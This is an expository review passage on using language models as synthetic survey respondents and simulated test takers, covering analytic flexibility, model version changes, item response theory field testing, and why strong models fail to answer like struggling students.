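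High agreement between two runs is not evidence of validity either. When a person gives the same answer a month apart, that suggests a settled view, but a model at a temperature near zero repeats its answer to almost any question. A model that always answers "unfair" has perfect test–retest agreement whether 90% or 10% of people would say so. Other reliability statistics can also make a model look better than it is. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) warn in *Plausible but Not Valid* that overly coherent synthetic answers make a scale look more consistent than human data would.

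### What repetition is good for

Asking a model the same question many times measures the model's own answer precisely. About 9,600 independent draws give a margin of error of one percentage point on a yes/no question, and a researcher who can read the model's probabilities directly doesn't need any draws. This precision helps when studying the model itself or checking whether a change in the prompt really altered its answers.

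Asking a model thousands of times also lets researchers compare many question wordings quickly. Testing 50 versions on 1,000 people each would take 50,000 interviews, while a model can answer all of them in an afternoon. If the model's estimates for two wordings are wrong by the same amount in the same direction, the difference between them is still correct. But if the model is 6 points too high on one wording and 2 points too high on the other, the difference is off by 4 points, however many times the researcher asks. Hou and Wang cite a 2024 study in which nine models' reactions to changes in wording did not reliably match people's. The best-scoring wordings are therefore candidates for a pilot with people.

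### Trying set-ups until one fits

Because repeating a test on a model is easy, a researcher can also try dozens of models, prompts and settings and report the one that gives the result they like best. Psychologists call this analytic flexibility, and it has produced many findings in human research that later studies could not reproduce.

In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Cummins (2025) measured how much flexibility researchers have when they simulate participants with a model. He simulated 85 people who had completed two questionnaires, one on whether people generally get what they deserve and one on gut feelings towards Black and white Americans. He did this in 252 ways, using nine models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5 mini, and varying the temperature or reasoning effort, the amount of demographic detail, and whether the model received the items one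 by one, a scale at a time or all at once.

The correlation between the two scales was 0.26 in real people. In the synthetic samples it ranged from −0.40 to 0.78, so a researcher could have reported a strong positive link, a clear negative one or none. The closest match, 0.24, came from GPT-3.5 Turbo at temperature 1. With only the temperature changed, the correlation was 0.00 at temperature 0.5 and −0.18 at temperature 1.5.

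Some of this spread is chance, because eighty-five people is a small sample. When Cummins split the real participants in half at random, the correlations in the two halves typically differed by 0.24, about as much as a synthetic sample differed from one of the halves. But chance does not explain the whole spread, because the samples generated at temperature zero, where a model's answers hardly vary between runs, also ranged from −0.40 to 0.78.

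The random splits also show how easy it is to find a set-up that does well by trying many. On average, 45% of the set-ups predicted one half of the participants better than the other half did. In 99.7% of the splits, at least one set-up did so, and a researcher who reported only that one could claim that a model had outperformed real people.

Argyle and colleagues had GPT-3 predict one survey answer from the others, and the pattern of associations in its predictions correlated at 0.72 with the human pattern. Cummins's second study repeated this task for 500 of the respondents with 66 set-ups and four later models. Fifty-three set-ups gave usable results, with correlations from 0.23 to 0.84 and a median of 0.58. The best set-up used GPT-3.5 Turbo at temperature 1.5 with full background information. Similar settings had done worse than most on the first task, so a set-up that works well for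 one question may work badly for another.

The remedy is to choose the set-up on one group of people and test it on another. When Cummins did this in the first study, the best set-up for the first half of the participants gave 0.169, almost the same as the human figure of 0.165. For the second half it gave −0.02, compared with a human figure of 0.36. In the second study, which had far more people, the best set-up's score fell only from 0.88 to 0.80. Cummins also recommends that researchers fix their human benchmark and measure of success in advance, and publish the results of every set-up they tried. All this takes human data and time, and he asks why a researcher would not use them for a human study instead.

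Zhou and colleagues reported that they kept the prompts and settings that came closest to their benchmarks with the fewest missing answers. This selection favored a close match, so it makes their conclusion that GPT-3.5's population differs from the real one more convincing. In a paper claiming a close match, the same selection would have exaggerated the result.

### When the model changes between measurements

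Suppose a firm asks its synthetic panel about the economy every month, and in September the share of optimists jumps from 52% to 57%. If the developer updated the model in August, the firm cannot tell whether the jump reflects the economy or the update. Hou and Wang treat version change as a separate source of variability, and the firm cannot use 10,000 answers from the old version to work out how far the new one will differ. Tigre and Souto treat their checks of a synthetic panel as specific to a family of questions, model version, prompt, population and time, so evidence that the old version was accurate does not automatically apply to the new one.

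Some models stay stable for a while. Zhou and colleagues ran their GPT-3.5 experiments several times between January and November 2024 and got stable results. Some developers also offer dated versions that are meant to stay the same, such as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o that Cummins used.

A fixed version creates a different problem for a monthly poll, because its training data end on a certain date. Unless the prompt supplies later news, the model cannot reflect later changes in opinion. The firm eventually has to switch versions, partly because developers retire old ones. Before switching, it can ask both versions the same questions in the same month, including some that a human sample has just answered. The difference between the versions' answers shows how much of any jump comes from the switch, and the human answers show which version is closer to people.

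## Can AI examinees try out test questions in place of students?

Experts who read a new exam question can guess how hard it is, but their guesses agree only moderately with how students later perform. Large testing programmes therefore field-test new questions on students, often by adding a few unscored ones to a real exam. *Artificial Intelligence in Large-Scale Assessment Programs* (Lorié and Dadey, 2026), a report for US state education departments from the non-profit Center for Assessment, describes field testing as among the most expensive and difficult parts of running a test. It can involve thousands of students per question. The English grammar questions used in *Field-Testing Multiple-Choice Questions With AI Examinees* (Maeda, 2024) had each been given to an average of 3,161 students.

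### What a field test has to find out

The board first wants to know how difficult a question is. The simplest measure is the share of students who answer it correctly, which test makers call facility. The board needs to know each question's difficulty to make next year's exam as hard as this year's. A computer-adaptive test, which picks each question to suit the student, needs a difficulty rating for every question in the bank.

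Discrimination is how well a question separates stronger students from weaker ones. A common measure is the correlation between getting the question right and scoring well on the whole test. If the best students miss a question as often as the worst, the question is probably ambiguous or measures something that the rest of the test does not.

In a multiple-choice test, the board also checks which students pick each wrong option, or distractor. A distractor that nobody picks is wasted, and one that the best students pick may be a second correct answer that the reviewers missed.

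The board also has to check fairness. A question shows differential item functioning when equally able students from different groups have different chances of answering it correctly. For example, a question about percentages that uses cricket scores may be harder for students who have never watched cricket, even if they are just as good at percentages.

Classical test theory uses these shares and correlations directly. They depend on who took the test, so the same question might have a facility of 80% in one school and 40% in another. Item response theory (IRT) addresses this problem by placing students and questions on a common scale.

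### The Rasch and two-parameter models

The simplest IRT model, the Rasch model, gives each student an ability *θ* and each question a difficulty *b*. The chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference between them:

P(correct) = exp(*θ* − *b*) / (1 + exp(*θ* − *b*))

Suppose the average student has an ability of 0, most students have abilities between −2 and 2, and a fractions question has a difficulty of 1. A student with an ability of 1 has a 50% chance of getting the question right. The average student has a chance of exp(−1) / (1 + exp(−1)), or 27%, and a strong student with an ability of 2 has a chance of 73%.

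The Rasch model assumes that all questions discriminate equally well. The two-parameter model adds a discrimination *a* for each question:

P(correct) = exp(1.7*a*(*θ* − *b*)) / (1 + exp(1.7*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

The 1.7 is a conventional scaling factor. If the fractions question has a discrimination of 1, the average student's chance is 15% and the strong student's is 85%. If its discrimination is 0.3, their chances are 38% and 62%. The difficulty is 1 in both cases, but the board learns much less about a student from the second version.

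Software estimates these numbers from a table of right and wrong answers by finding the values that make those answers most likely. In an AI field test, models supply the answers, and the board can leave the rest of its procedure unchanged.

### Models that take the test without special training

The easiest method is to give a model each question and record how much probability it assigns to the correct option. In *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025) did this with 18 open models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2, Phi and Qwen 2.5 families. They used 549 reading, history and economics questions from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a US government test, and 504 Cambridge reading questions for learners of English. If the models resembled students, they would assign more probability to the correct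 option on questions that more students get right.

The correlation ranged from 0.32 to 0.56 across models on the easiest Cambridge questions and was generally weaker elsewhere. When Säuberli and colleagues used item response theory (IRT) to estimate how an average student would do, some models were more confident on the fourth-grade history questions that students found harder. These were best-case results, because the researchers had tuned each model's temperature to human answers to the same questions. The models also resembled one another much more than they resembled students.

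A pool of very different models might be more varied. Liu, Bhandari and Pardos (2024), in *Leveraging LLM-Respondents for Item Evaluation*, had six models each answer 20 college algebra questions 150 times. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2, Llama 3, Google's Gemini-Pro and Cohere's Command R Plus. At least 99 US undergraduates had also answered each question. The students' abilities had a standard deviation of 0.98, compared with 0.29 to 0.58 across a single model's 150 attempts.

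GPT-3.5 nevertheless ranked the questions by difficulty in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.87. With so few questions, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.70 to 0.95. Its difficulty estimates were typically off by 1.90 points on the IRT scale, which is nearly the gap between the average student and the strong student in the example above.

Liu and colleagues built the pool by finding the closest synthetic match for each of 50 students and then drawing more synthetic respondents from the six models in the same proportions as among the matches. The table compares the results with difficulties estimated from all the students.

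| Who answered | Rank correlation | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 students | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| 100 synthetic respondents from the pool | 0.86 | 1.78 |
| 50 students and 50 synthetic respondents | 0.93 | 0.71 |

Adding synthetic respondents to the 50 students improved the ranking of questions by difficulty but made the difficulty estimates less accurate. The 50 students were also part of the group that set the benchmark, so the results in both rows that include them look better than they should.

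### Role-played classrooms and skill profiles

A single model can also simulate a whole class. Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Take Out Your Calculators*, using 631 NAEP mathematics questions for grades 4, 8 and 12. They told ten open models to answer as pupils at one of NAEP's four achievement levels and gave them a description of what pupils at that level can do. A class of 300 had 75 pupils at the lowest level, 105 at the next, 75 at the third and 45 at the top.

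Averaging three of Google's Gemma models gave the best results. The share of simulated pupils who answered each question correctly correlated with the real share at 0.75 in grade 4, 0.76 in grade 8 and 0.82 in grade 12. Acquaye and colleagues chose these three models because they had done best on the same questions, so the figures are somewhat optimistic. Averaging all ten models gave correlations of 0.73, 0.72 and 0.74.

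Models that were worse at mathematics often simulated classes better, probably because a model that can solve nearly everything makes too few of the mistakes that struggling pupils make. Gemma-2-9b solved 72% of the questions when it answered as itself, and its simulated classes reached correlations of 0.61 to 0.74. Qwen2.5-32B solved 93% and reached 0.51 to 0.62. However, being worse at mathematics did not guarantee better simulated classes. Llama-3-8b and Gemma-3-27b were about equally good at mathematics, but the correlations were at most 0.44 for Llama and at least 0.70 for Gemma.

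Giving the pupils names also helped. A Gemma-2-9b class of 50 with varied first names did at least as well in every grade as a class of 300 without names. Acquaye and colleagues do not know why. The names may make the prompts more specific, or they may trigger stereotypes about who is good at mathematics.

NAEP publishes its questions and results, so the models may have seen both in training. Acquaye and colleagues reply that when the models were asked directly how many pupils would succeed, their estimates had correlations of only −0.14 to 0.14 with the actual results, and GPT-4o did little better. The models therefore probably had not memorised the results, though they may still have known the questions.

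Achievement levels rank students on a single scale, but two students with the same score may have different gaps in their knowledge. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes each examinee by five skills, such as simplifying fractions or borrowing from a whole number. An examinee either has or lacks each skill, which gives 2⁵ = 32 possible profiles. Using eight model set-ups, the researchers tried these profiles on 15 fraction problems that 536 middle-school students had answered.

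Without profiles, even the model with the most varied answers, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was much too uniform. It produced only five different patterns of right and wrong answers across 536 simulated examinees, 64% of whom answered every question correctly. The real students produced 267 patterns, and the model produced 133 when it was given randomly assigned profiles.

Profiles also improved the estimates of difficulty. For Gemini 3.0 Flash with its reasoning mode on, the rank correlation rose from 0.24 to 0.86, and the typical error fell from 6.31 to 1.30. When Zhou and colleagues matched the mix of profiles to that of the real students, the correlation reached 0.90 and the error fell to 0.90. But they calculated that mix from the same student answers they used as the benchmark. An exam board would have to estimate it from an earlier group of students.

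The results suggest that stronger models can be useful if the prompt specifies exactly what the examinee cannot do. With random profiles and reasoning switched off, Gemini 3.0 Flash reached only 0.54. Qwen 3.5 27B ordered the questions slightly worse with profiles than without. Even when told that it had all five skills, it performed only as well as an average student.

The language-testing company LanguageCert tried a similar method on its own exam. Coniam, Milanovic and Lampropoulou (*Exploring LLM Simulations for Pre-Operational Prediction of Reading Test Item Difficulty*, 2026) used a 30-question reading test that 671 people had taken. In mid-2025, they asked GPT-4 to answer as 671 test takers with the same mix of language levels as the real ones, and gave it a syllabus for each level.

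GPT-4's simulated test takers matched people closely on the test as a whole, but much less closely on individual questions. They answered 55% of questions correctly on average, compared with 57% for people, and the simulated test was almost exactly as reliable as the real one. On one question, 84% of the simulated test takers and 38% of people answered correctly, and on another, 34% and 79% did. Across the 30 questions in the published table, the correlation between the simulated and real shares of correct answers is about 0.45. The simulated test takers tended to do worse on later questions, and a rule that assumed each question was harder than the one before would have reached a correlation of about 0.42.

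### Examinees trained on old questions

An established testing programme can train models on its thousands of old questions with known statistics. Maeda, of the US testing organisation Smarter Balanced, set aside 70 of 466 grammar questions to serve as new ones. He used the other 396 to train 61 copies of DeBERTa-v3-large, a 2021 language model that is tiny by current standards. Each copy had a fixed ability, from −3 to 3 in steps of 0.1.

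For each old question, the two-parameter model gave the chance that a student of that ability would answer correctly. Maeda divided the remaining probability among the wrong options according to how often real students had picked them. He then trained each copy to reproduce these probabilities from the text of the options. To simulate a grade, he drew 10,000 examinees from the 61 copies, choosing each ability level as often as it occurs among real students in that grade.

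On the 70 new questions, the predicted chances of a correct answer correlated at 0.82 with the true ones. This correlation covers every combination of question and ability, so it partly reflects the fact that an examinee built to have an ability of 3 will usually do better than one built to have an ability of −3. It does not measure how accurately the questions' difficulties were estimated. The correlation was 0.49 for the share of pupils who answered each question correctly and 0.50 for discrimination.

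For the difficulty *b*, the correlation was only 0.08, mainly because the method failed completely on 11 of the 70 questions, where the weakest and strongest AI examinees had about the same chance of success. Without those 11, it was 0.59. But a board with new questions would not know the true values, and might struggle to tell whether low estimated discrimination came from a faulty question or a faulty model.

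For comparison, Maeda simulated a field test with 1,000 students per question, and the estimated question difficulties correlated at 0.99 with the true ones. He notes that this comparison favours the human field test, because he generated the students' answers from the same values he treated as true.

Researchers can also use old questions to train a program to combine several clues about difficulty. In *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026) studied 667 questions from the US medical licensing exam and 528 from the exam for physician assistants. Thirteen open models answered the questions as examinees. Six of them also acted as judges, rating each question's difficulty and choosing the harder of two questions.

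A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model turns such pairwise judgments into a difficulty scale. It uses the same formula as the Rasch model, with a second question in place of the student. The best judge, Gemma 4 31B, picked the harder question about 64% of the time. On the questions used for training, its scale had rank correlations of 0.42 and 0.44 with real difficulty, compared with 0.33 and 0.39 for the best examinee models.

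Xiong and colleagues then combined these clues with simple features such as question length and tested the combinations on held-back questions. The best combinations reached correlations of 0.45 for the medical exam and 0.49 for the physician assistant exam. Adding the AI examinees' answers to the pairwise judgments of difficulty improved the correlation by only 0.02 to 0.03, which could be chance. Claude Opus 5, a much stronger commercial model, did about as well as the best combinations just by rating each question's difficulty once.

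### Which methods need students' answers

A board with a completely new exam has no past student answers, so it can use only some of these methods. The table shows how much student data each one used and how well its estimates matched real difficulty. Some studies measured difficulty by the share of correct answers and others by IRT, so the correlations are only roughly comparable.

| Method | Student data it used | Test questions | Best correlation |
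|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 alone (Liu and colleagues) | None | 20 algebra | 0.87 |
| Random skill profiles (Zhou and colleagues) | None | 15 fractions | 0.86 |
| Role-played classes (Acquaye and colleagues) | Real results, to choose the best models | 631 mathematics | 0.75 to 0.82 |
| Realistic skill profiles (Zhou and colleagues) | How common each profile is | 15 fractions | 0.90 |
| Role-play with a syllabus (Coniam and colleagues) | Mix of language levels | 30 reading | 0.45 |
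| Pool of six models (Liu and colleagues) | Answers from 50 students | 20 algebra | 0.86 |
| Trained examinees (Maeda) | Statistics for 396 old questions | 70 grammar | 0.49 |
| Combined judges and examinees (Xiong and colleagues) | Difficulties of 466 and 370 old questions | 201 and 158 medical | 0.45 and 0.49 |

The highest correlations come from mathematics, where a problem with more steps is usually harder. Medical question writers follow rules against long-winded wording and misleading details, so the text contains fewer clues to difficulty. No study has compared all these methods on the same questions, so the correlations don't show that student data makes the estimates worse.

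### Why the right order is not enough

Suppose three new questions have true difficulties of −1, 0 and 1, and responses from AI examinees give estimates of −3, −2 and −1. The correlation is 1. But the Rasch formula depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty, so lowering every question's estimated difficulty by 2 also lowers every student's estimated ability by 2. If the board scored students on these questions alone, it would place an average student in the bottom 3%. It could still rank the students who took this test, but it could not compare them with last year's students or apply a fixed pass mark.

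A small typical error can be just as misleading. In the algebra study, Llama 2 had a smaller typical error than GPT-3.5 (1.37 versus 1.90), but its ordering of the questions was unrelated to the real one. Boards therefore need to check both the typical error and the ordering.

To replace students, AI would have to estimate a question's difficulty about as precisely as they do. When students' abilities are close to that difficulty, the Rasch model gives a standard error of about 2/√*n* for an estimate from *n* students, or 0.2 for 100 students and 0.06 for 1,000. The best typical error for the physician assistant questions was about 1.0, which is what the formula gives for only four students. The formula is unreliable for such small numbers, but the result is consistent with Huang and colleagues' finding, described earlier, that models were worth about 20 pupils or fewer on school mathematics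 questions.

Accurate student scores are also weak evidence that a method's question statistics are accurate. When Maeda used the AI estimates to score simulated students on 40 questions, the scores correlated at 0.90 with true ability. A simpler method that gave all the questions almost identical statistics reached 0.91. Students who answer more questions correctly tend to be more able, so even poor question statistics can rank them well. But the AI estimates also overstated students' ability by an average of 0.26 points, which matters if the test has a pass mark.

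Discrimination is harder to predict than difficulty. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels*, tested 42 models, including GPT-5.5, on 793 Cambridge reading questions. The models' direct estimates of discrimination had a typical correlation of 0.01 with the real values among questions for the same language level. The best of 168 combinations of model and prompt reached 0.17.

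They did slightly better by having the models answer the questions, both without a persona and as test takers of low, medium and high proficiency. They treated each combination of model and prompt as one examinee and calculated discrimination in the usual way, which gave a correlation of 0.23. But the personas contributed almost nothing. Only 8 of the 42 models scored higher with each step up in assigned proficiency, and the average gap between the low- and high-proficiency personas was about half a percentage point. The useful information came from differences between strong and weak models, which only partly resemble differences between strong and weak readers.

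Even a correlation of 0.23 can help a board decide which questions to check first. If reviewers checked the fifth of the questions with the lowest predicted discrimination, they would find 41% of those that really discriminate poorly, about twice as many as by choosing at random. But nearly three-quarters of the questions they checked would be fine.

Models are also poor at predicting which wrong answers students choose. In the study by Säuberli and colleagues, almost none of the models beat a baseline that assumed students choose each wrong answer equally often. Acquaye and colleagues found that the most popular wrong option among simulated pupils was also the most popular among real pupils on 31% to 47% of questions. They put chance at 25% for a question with four options, but it should be a third, because only three of the options are wrong. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.32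 for how popular each wrong option was, but only 0.09 for whether it attracted weaker readers more than stronger ones. A board needs the second measure to spot a wrong option that attracts its best students.

There is even less evidence on fairness. Maeda considers testing for differential item functioning necessary before high-stakes use, but did not do it. The skill profiles can show how a question works for students with unusual gaps in their knowledge, but not whether it disadvantages girls or recent immigrants. Acquaye and colleagues found that their simulated results correlated about equally well with boys' and girls' results, although a question can be unfair to one group even when the overall correlations are high for both.

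### What testing organisations conclude

Lorié and Dadey conclude that AI can supplement data from students but cannot replace it. The use they describe in most detail is choosing which questions to field-test. A testing programme often has more new questions than free slots in its exams, and a model could pick those most likely to have the right difficulty and least likely to be unfair. On fairness, they cite Maeda and Lu (2025), who used about 42,000 questions to predict differential item functioning and link it to particular words and phrases. Lorié and Dadey consider such predictions a rough check that could help question writers.

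They also discuss using predicted difficulties as a starting point, so that fewer students have to answer each question. With predictions as rough as those for the physician assistant exam, the saving would be small. Suppose a model predicts a difficulty of 1.0 with a standard error of 1.0, and 25 students give an estimate of 0.2 with a standard error of 0.4. Weighting the two estimates by their precision gives a difficulty of 0.31 with a standard error of 0.37. The board could get the same standard error by testing four more students instead.

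Lorié and Dadey warn that a state may not be able to use smaller samples even where they work in a study. A smaller group may no longer represent all the state's students, and security rules may forbid sending secret questions to a commercial model. However, on the two medical exams, open models that a board could run itself matched Claude Opus 5.

The organisations that tested the methods on their own exams are similarly cautious. Coniam and colleagues judge their simulation too unstable for individual questions in high-stakes tests, and suggest that models trained on large banks of old questions may work better. Xiong and two co-authors who work for the body that certifies physician assistants, Walker and Jiang, write that the correlations are too low to justify dropping trials on real test takers. They propose using the predictions to support estimates from small samples and to flag for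 review any questions that look unusually easy or hard.

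## Why do capable models fail to answer like struggling students?

The algebra questions 2(*x* + 4) = 12 and 2*x* + 8 = 12 both have the answer 2. A student who believes that the 2 outside the bracket multiplies only the first term turns the first equation into 2*x* + 4 = 12 and answers 4. She will probably make this mistake every time, yet solve the second equation correctly. A systematic wrong belief like hers is called a misconception. If many students share it, the first question is much harder than the second, and 4 is its most common wrong answer.

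An AI examinee that makes errors at random can match a student's total score, but it will fail every question equally often, so easy and hard questions look equally difficult. Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, tested this with reading questions that 2,359 Norwegian pupils aged 8 to 11 had answered. They took two models' nearly perfect answers and made correct ones wrong at random until the average score matched the pupils'. The resulting question difficulties barely correlated with the real ones.

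### Hard for people, easy for models

*Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared how hard 4,183 exam questions are for people and for 21 models, from Llama 2 to GPT-5. Each model was given questions with their correct answers and rated how difficult students would find them. Each model also answered the questions itself, and the researchers estimated difficulty from all 21 models' answers, as if the models were a class of students.

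The ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.28 with real difficulty. GPT-4.1 did best, with an average of 0.44 over the four exams, while the newer GPT-5 reached 0.34.

| Exam | Average model's ratings | GPT-4.1's ratings | GPT-5's ratings | All models' answers | Hardest third of questions that over 90% of models solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.13 | 70.4% |
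| Cambridge English reading | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 22.1% |
| SAT reading and writing | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 25.5% |
| SAT mathematics | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 32.2% |

The combined answers of all 21 models predicted difficulty about as well as the average model's ratings did, but less well than the ratings of the models that judged difficulty best. Li and colleagues' conclusion that models' answers are a worse guide to difficulty than their ratings therefore holds only against the best judges' ratings.

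The last column shows why the answers contain so little information. On the medical exam, at least 90% of the models solved 75.6% of all questions and 70.4% of those that people found hardest, so a question's difficulty for people made little difference to whether models solved it. The opposite mismatch was rare. On every exam, most models failed no more than 1.3% of the third of questions that people found easiest.

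The models' ratings also agreed more with one another than with real difficulty, especially among the more capable models, and clustered at the easy end of the scale. Averaging them therefore had mixed results. On SAT mathematics, averaging up to 14 of the most accurate raters raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.66. On the medical exam, adding weaker models to the best ones lowered the correlation straight away.

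The models were poor even at judging which questions were difficult for themselves. On average, a model rated a question it got wrong as harder than one it got right 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-5 reached 67%.

Li and colleagues call the problem the curse of knowledge, a term for how hard it is for people to imagine not knowing something they know. They suggest that the models' tendency to answer correctly overrides instructions to play a weak student. This explanation fits their results, but they did not test it directly.

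### What a perfect score says about a question

Under the Rasch model, described in the previous section, one answer gives *p*(1 − *p*) units of information about a question's difficulty, where *p* is the examinee's chance of answering correctly. For a student whose ability equals the difficulty, *p* is 50% and the information is 0.25. For an examinee whose ability is four units above the difficulty, *p* is 98.2% and the information is about 0.018, or about one fourteenth as much. So 1,000 such examinees give about as much information as 71 well-matched students.

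Suppose an exam board wants to compare a question of difficulty 0 with one of difficulty −1. Out of 100 average students, about 50 will answer the first correctly and 73 the second. Out of 100 examinees with an ability of 4, about 98 will answer the first correctly and 99 the second, and chance could easily reverse a difference of one answer.

If every examinee answers every question correctly, the data cannot be used to rank the questions by difficulty. A lower difficulty estimate always fits better, so no finite value is best. The software returns either an arbitrary large negative number or an estimate based on its built-in assumptions.

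This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that strong models make their occasional mistakes on the same questions that students find hard. A model may instead get a question wrong because the wording is ambiguous or a picture is missing.

Reading a model's answer probabilities recovers some of the lost information. A model that gives the correct option a probability of 99% on one question and 70% on another will usually get both right, but the probabilities still distinguish the questions. The best examinees in the study by Xiong and colleagues were scored this way, and their answers correlated with difficulty at 0.33 and 0.39 on the two medical exams. Marking answers right or wrong gave at most 0.27 on either exam.

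### Telling a model to be a weak student

Li and colleagues also told the models to answer as a weak student, which typically changed their scores by less than one percentage point. GPT-5's score fell from 94.6% to 93.9% on the medical exam and rose from 97.6% to 97.8% on SAT reading and writing. The prompts deliberately said little about what a weak student is like, so the study shows that simply telling a model to be a weak student does not make it answer like one.

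Newer models respond to such labels in much the same way. Balog and Bakken told six models to answer as a typical Norwegian fifth-grader who "may not always answer correctly". Real pupils got 68.7% of the questions right, while GPT-5.4 got 97.4% and Gemini 3.7 Flash got 98.5%. Random guessing produced a spread of scores closer to the pupils' than any model did.

In *From Mastery Profile to Simulated Response* (2026), An, Wang and colleagues asked models to answer 377 SAT algebra questions as a struggling student with low mastery of most algebra concepts. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite still scored 96.8%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini scored over 99%.

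Yet the same kind of prompt can change a model's opinions. In *Two-Faced Social Agents*, Suresh (2025) gave GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fifteen personas from different social classes. On questions about preferences, such as taking risks or spending a windfall, the answers differed by class, with an average effect size of 0.52 to 0.58, conventionally considered medium. But on 28 SAT mathematics questions, GPT-5 and Gemini scored 100% in every role, which Suresh calls context collapse.

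Claude's poorer personas averaged 95.0% and its richer ones 91.1%, whereas richer students do better on the real SAT. A larger test with 45 personas and 54 questions confirmed the reversal. Suresh suggests that training Claude to avoid stereotypes may have made it overcompensate.

Training rewards models for finding the correct answer to a mathematics question. A question about risk has no correct answer, so the persona can affect how the model responds. But this effect shows only that the personas' preferences differ from one another, and they may not differ as real people's do. Varied opinions are therefore not evidence that a model can also simulate varied ability.

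### Misconceptions that vanish when a teacher objects

A model may not keep to a mistake even when the prompt supplies it. In *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026) told seven open models to play a student who had given a particular wrong answer, then added a teacher's reply. The teacher addressed the misconception behind the answer, addressed a different one, or only said the answer was wrong. A student who really held the misconception should switch to the correct answer much more often when the teacher addresses it.

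On arithmetic problems, GPT-OSS-120B switched to the correct answer 96% of the time after the relevant reply, 94% after the irrelevant one and 93% after being told only that it was wrong. The score used by Do and colleagues is the first rate minus the average of the other two, which is about 0.02 here. The highest score across all models, prompts and datasets was 0.14. The models that solved problems best without guidance were the least selective.

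Some models could explain the misconception convincingly before the teacher replied, but then abandoned it. The test was demanding because the prompt gave the wrong answer without naming the misconception behind it. Do and colleagues also had no real students to compare with, and some students would surely find the right answer after hearing only that theirs was wrong. Still, the models switched over 90% of the time after irrelevant advice, which suggests that they were solving the problem again.

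An ordinary exam gives no feedback, so this failure matters more to people who use simulated students to train teachers or test tutoring software. Instructors have also found simulated students too attentive, too sophisticated in their language and emotionally flat, according to research summarised in *StudentSim* (2026).

### Training models to make particular mistakes

Fine-tuning can make a misconception last longer. Do and colleagues trained two small models on examples of students who give up an error only when the teacher addresses it. On arithmetic problems, selectivity scores rose by 0.56 for Qwen3-4B and 0.45 for Llama 3.1 8B. On a more varied set of mathematics questions, they rose by 0.25 and 0.09. GPT-4o-mini wrote the examples, so the models learned the researchers' view of how a student ought to behave rather than the behavior of real students.

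In *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained three small models to make specific algebra mistakes, including the bracket error at the start of this section. When they trained a model on one misconception alone, it also made the error on problems where it did not belong. Adding correct examples, in some cases only a quarter as many as the faulty ones, largely restored accuracy on the other problems, and the model still made the intended mistake at least 90% of the time.

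The training examples had to show each step of the working. Models trained on final answers alone reproduced the intended mistake less than 30% of the time, even after 1,600 examples. This is a serious obstacle for exam boards, because most of their records contain only the option a student chose. Liu and colleagues generated the worked solutions with a program. Even with the working included, 80 examples per misconception were too few for nine of the ten misconceptions in one experiment. A single class would rarely provide that many.

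Training on real answers can at least teach a model how many questions different students get wrong. Zhou and colleagues, who developed the skill profiles for fraction problems, cite one such method, SMART (Scarlatos et al., 2025). When the prompt gave a student's ability only as a number, the agreement between assigned and simulated ability was 0.02 to 0.04. Fine-tuning raised it to between 0.73 and 0.77.

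*HACHIMI-II* (October 2026) replaces role-play with a model of learner behaviour. On the ENEM, Brazil's college admission exam, the weakest third of students answered 22% of the questions correctly, but role-playing simulators had them answering 78% to 83% correctly. On each of three datasets, HACHIMI-II's average score was within two points of the real average, and its gap between strong and weak students was about the right size.

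HACHIMI-II was less accurate at predicting individual answers. It matched the real result for 75%, 61% and 63% of student-question pairs in the three datasets. Students in the first dataset averaged 83%, so predicting a correct answer every time would have matched about 83% of the results, more than HACHIMI-II did. The realistic spread of scores is therefore better evidence for the method than the individual matches.

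### Remedies without training

Zhou and colleagues call their use of skill profiles cognitive diagnostic profiling. As the previous section described, it made some models much better at ranking questions by difficulty. They prompt the model to act as an experienced teacher who predicts exactly what a particular student would write, rather than as the student.

It may matter whether a model is asked to play the student or to predict the student's answers. An and colleagues tried both with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, using the same list of skills. The model scored 96.8% when it answered as the struggling student and 86.5% when it predicted the student's answers as a teacher. The second figure is still far too high, perhaps because labels such as "linear equations in one variable" give less information about the likely mistake than Zhou and colleagues' descriptions do.

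With those descriptions, all eight model set-ups ranked the profiles well. The average score for each profile correlated at 0.92 to 0.98 with the score expected of real students with the same skills. But the scores could be far off. On the 15-question test, Mistral Small 3.2 scored 4.2 points too low on average, and DeepSeek V3.2 with reasoning scored 2.8 points too high. Simulated students with the same profile were also too alike. When the mix of profiles matched the real class, a third of Gemini 3.1 Pro's simulated students had the same pattern of right and wrong answers, whereas only 10% of real students shared their most common pattern.

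An and colleagues go further and don't let the language model choose the student's answers. They list 864 facts and procedures from an algebra textbook and work out which ones each question requires. Each simulated student has a set probability of knowing each one, and random draws determine which steps fail and, where possible, which wrong option results. The language model only writes an explanation to match. Scores ranged from 85.2% for a near-expert to 44.1% for a struggling student. But these scores depend on probabilities that An and colleagues chose themselves, with no student records to check them against.

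Balog and Bakken instead limit what the model can remember. The model reads a text, writes down at most four facts, and then answers from those facts alone. This brought Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite within 3.1 percentage points of the pupils' average score and GPT-5.4 within 12.9. Choosing the facts at random worked about as well as keeping the most important ones.

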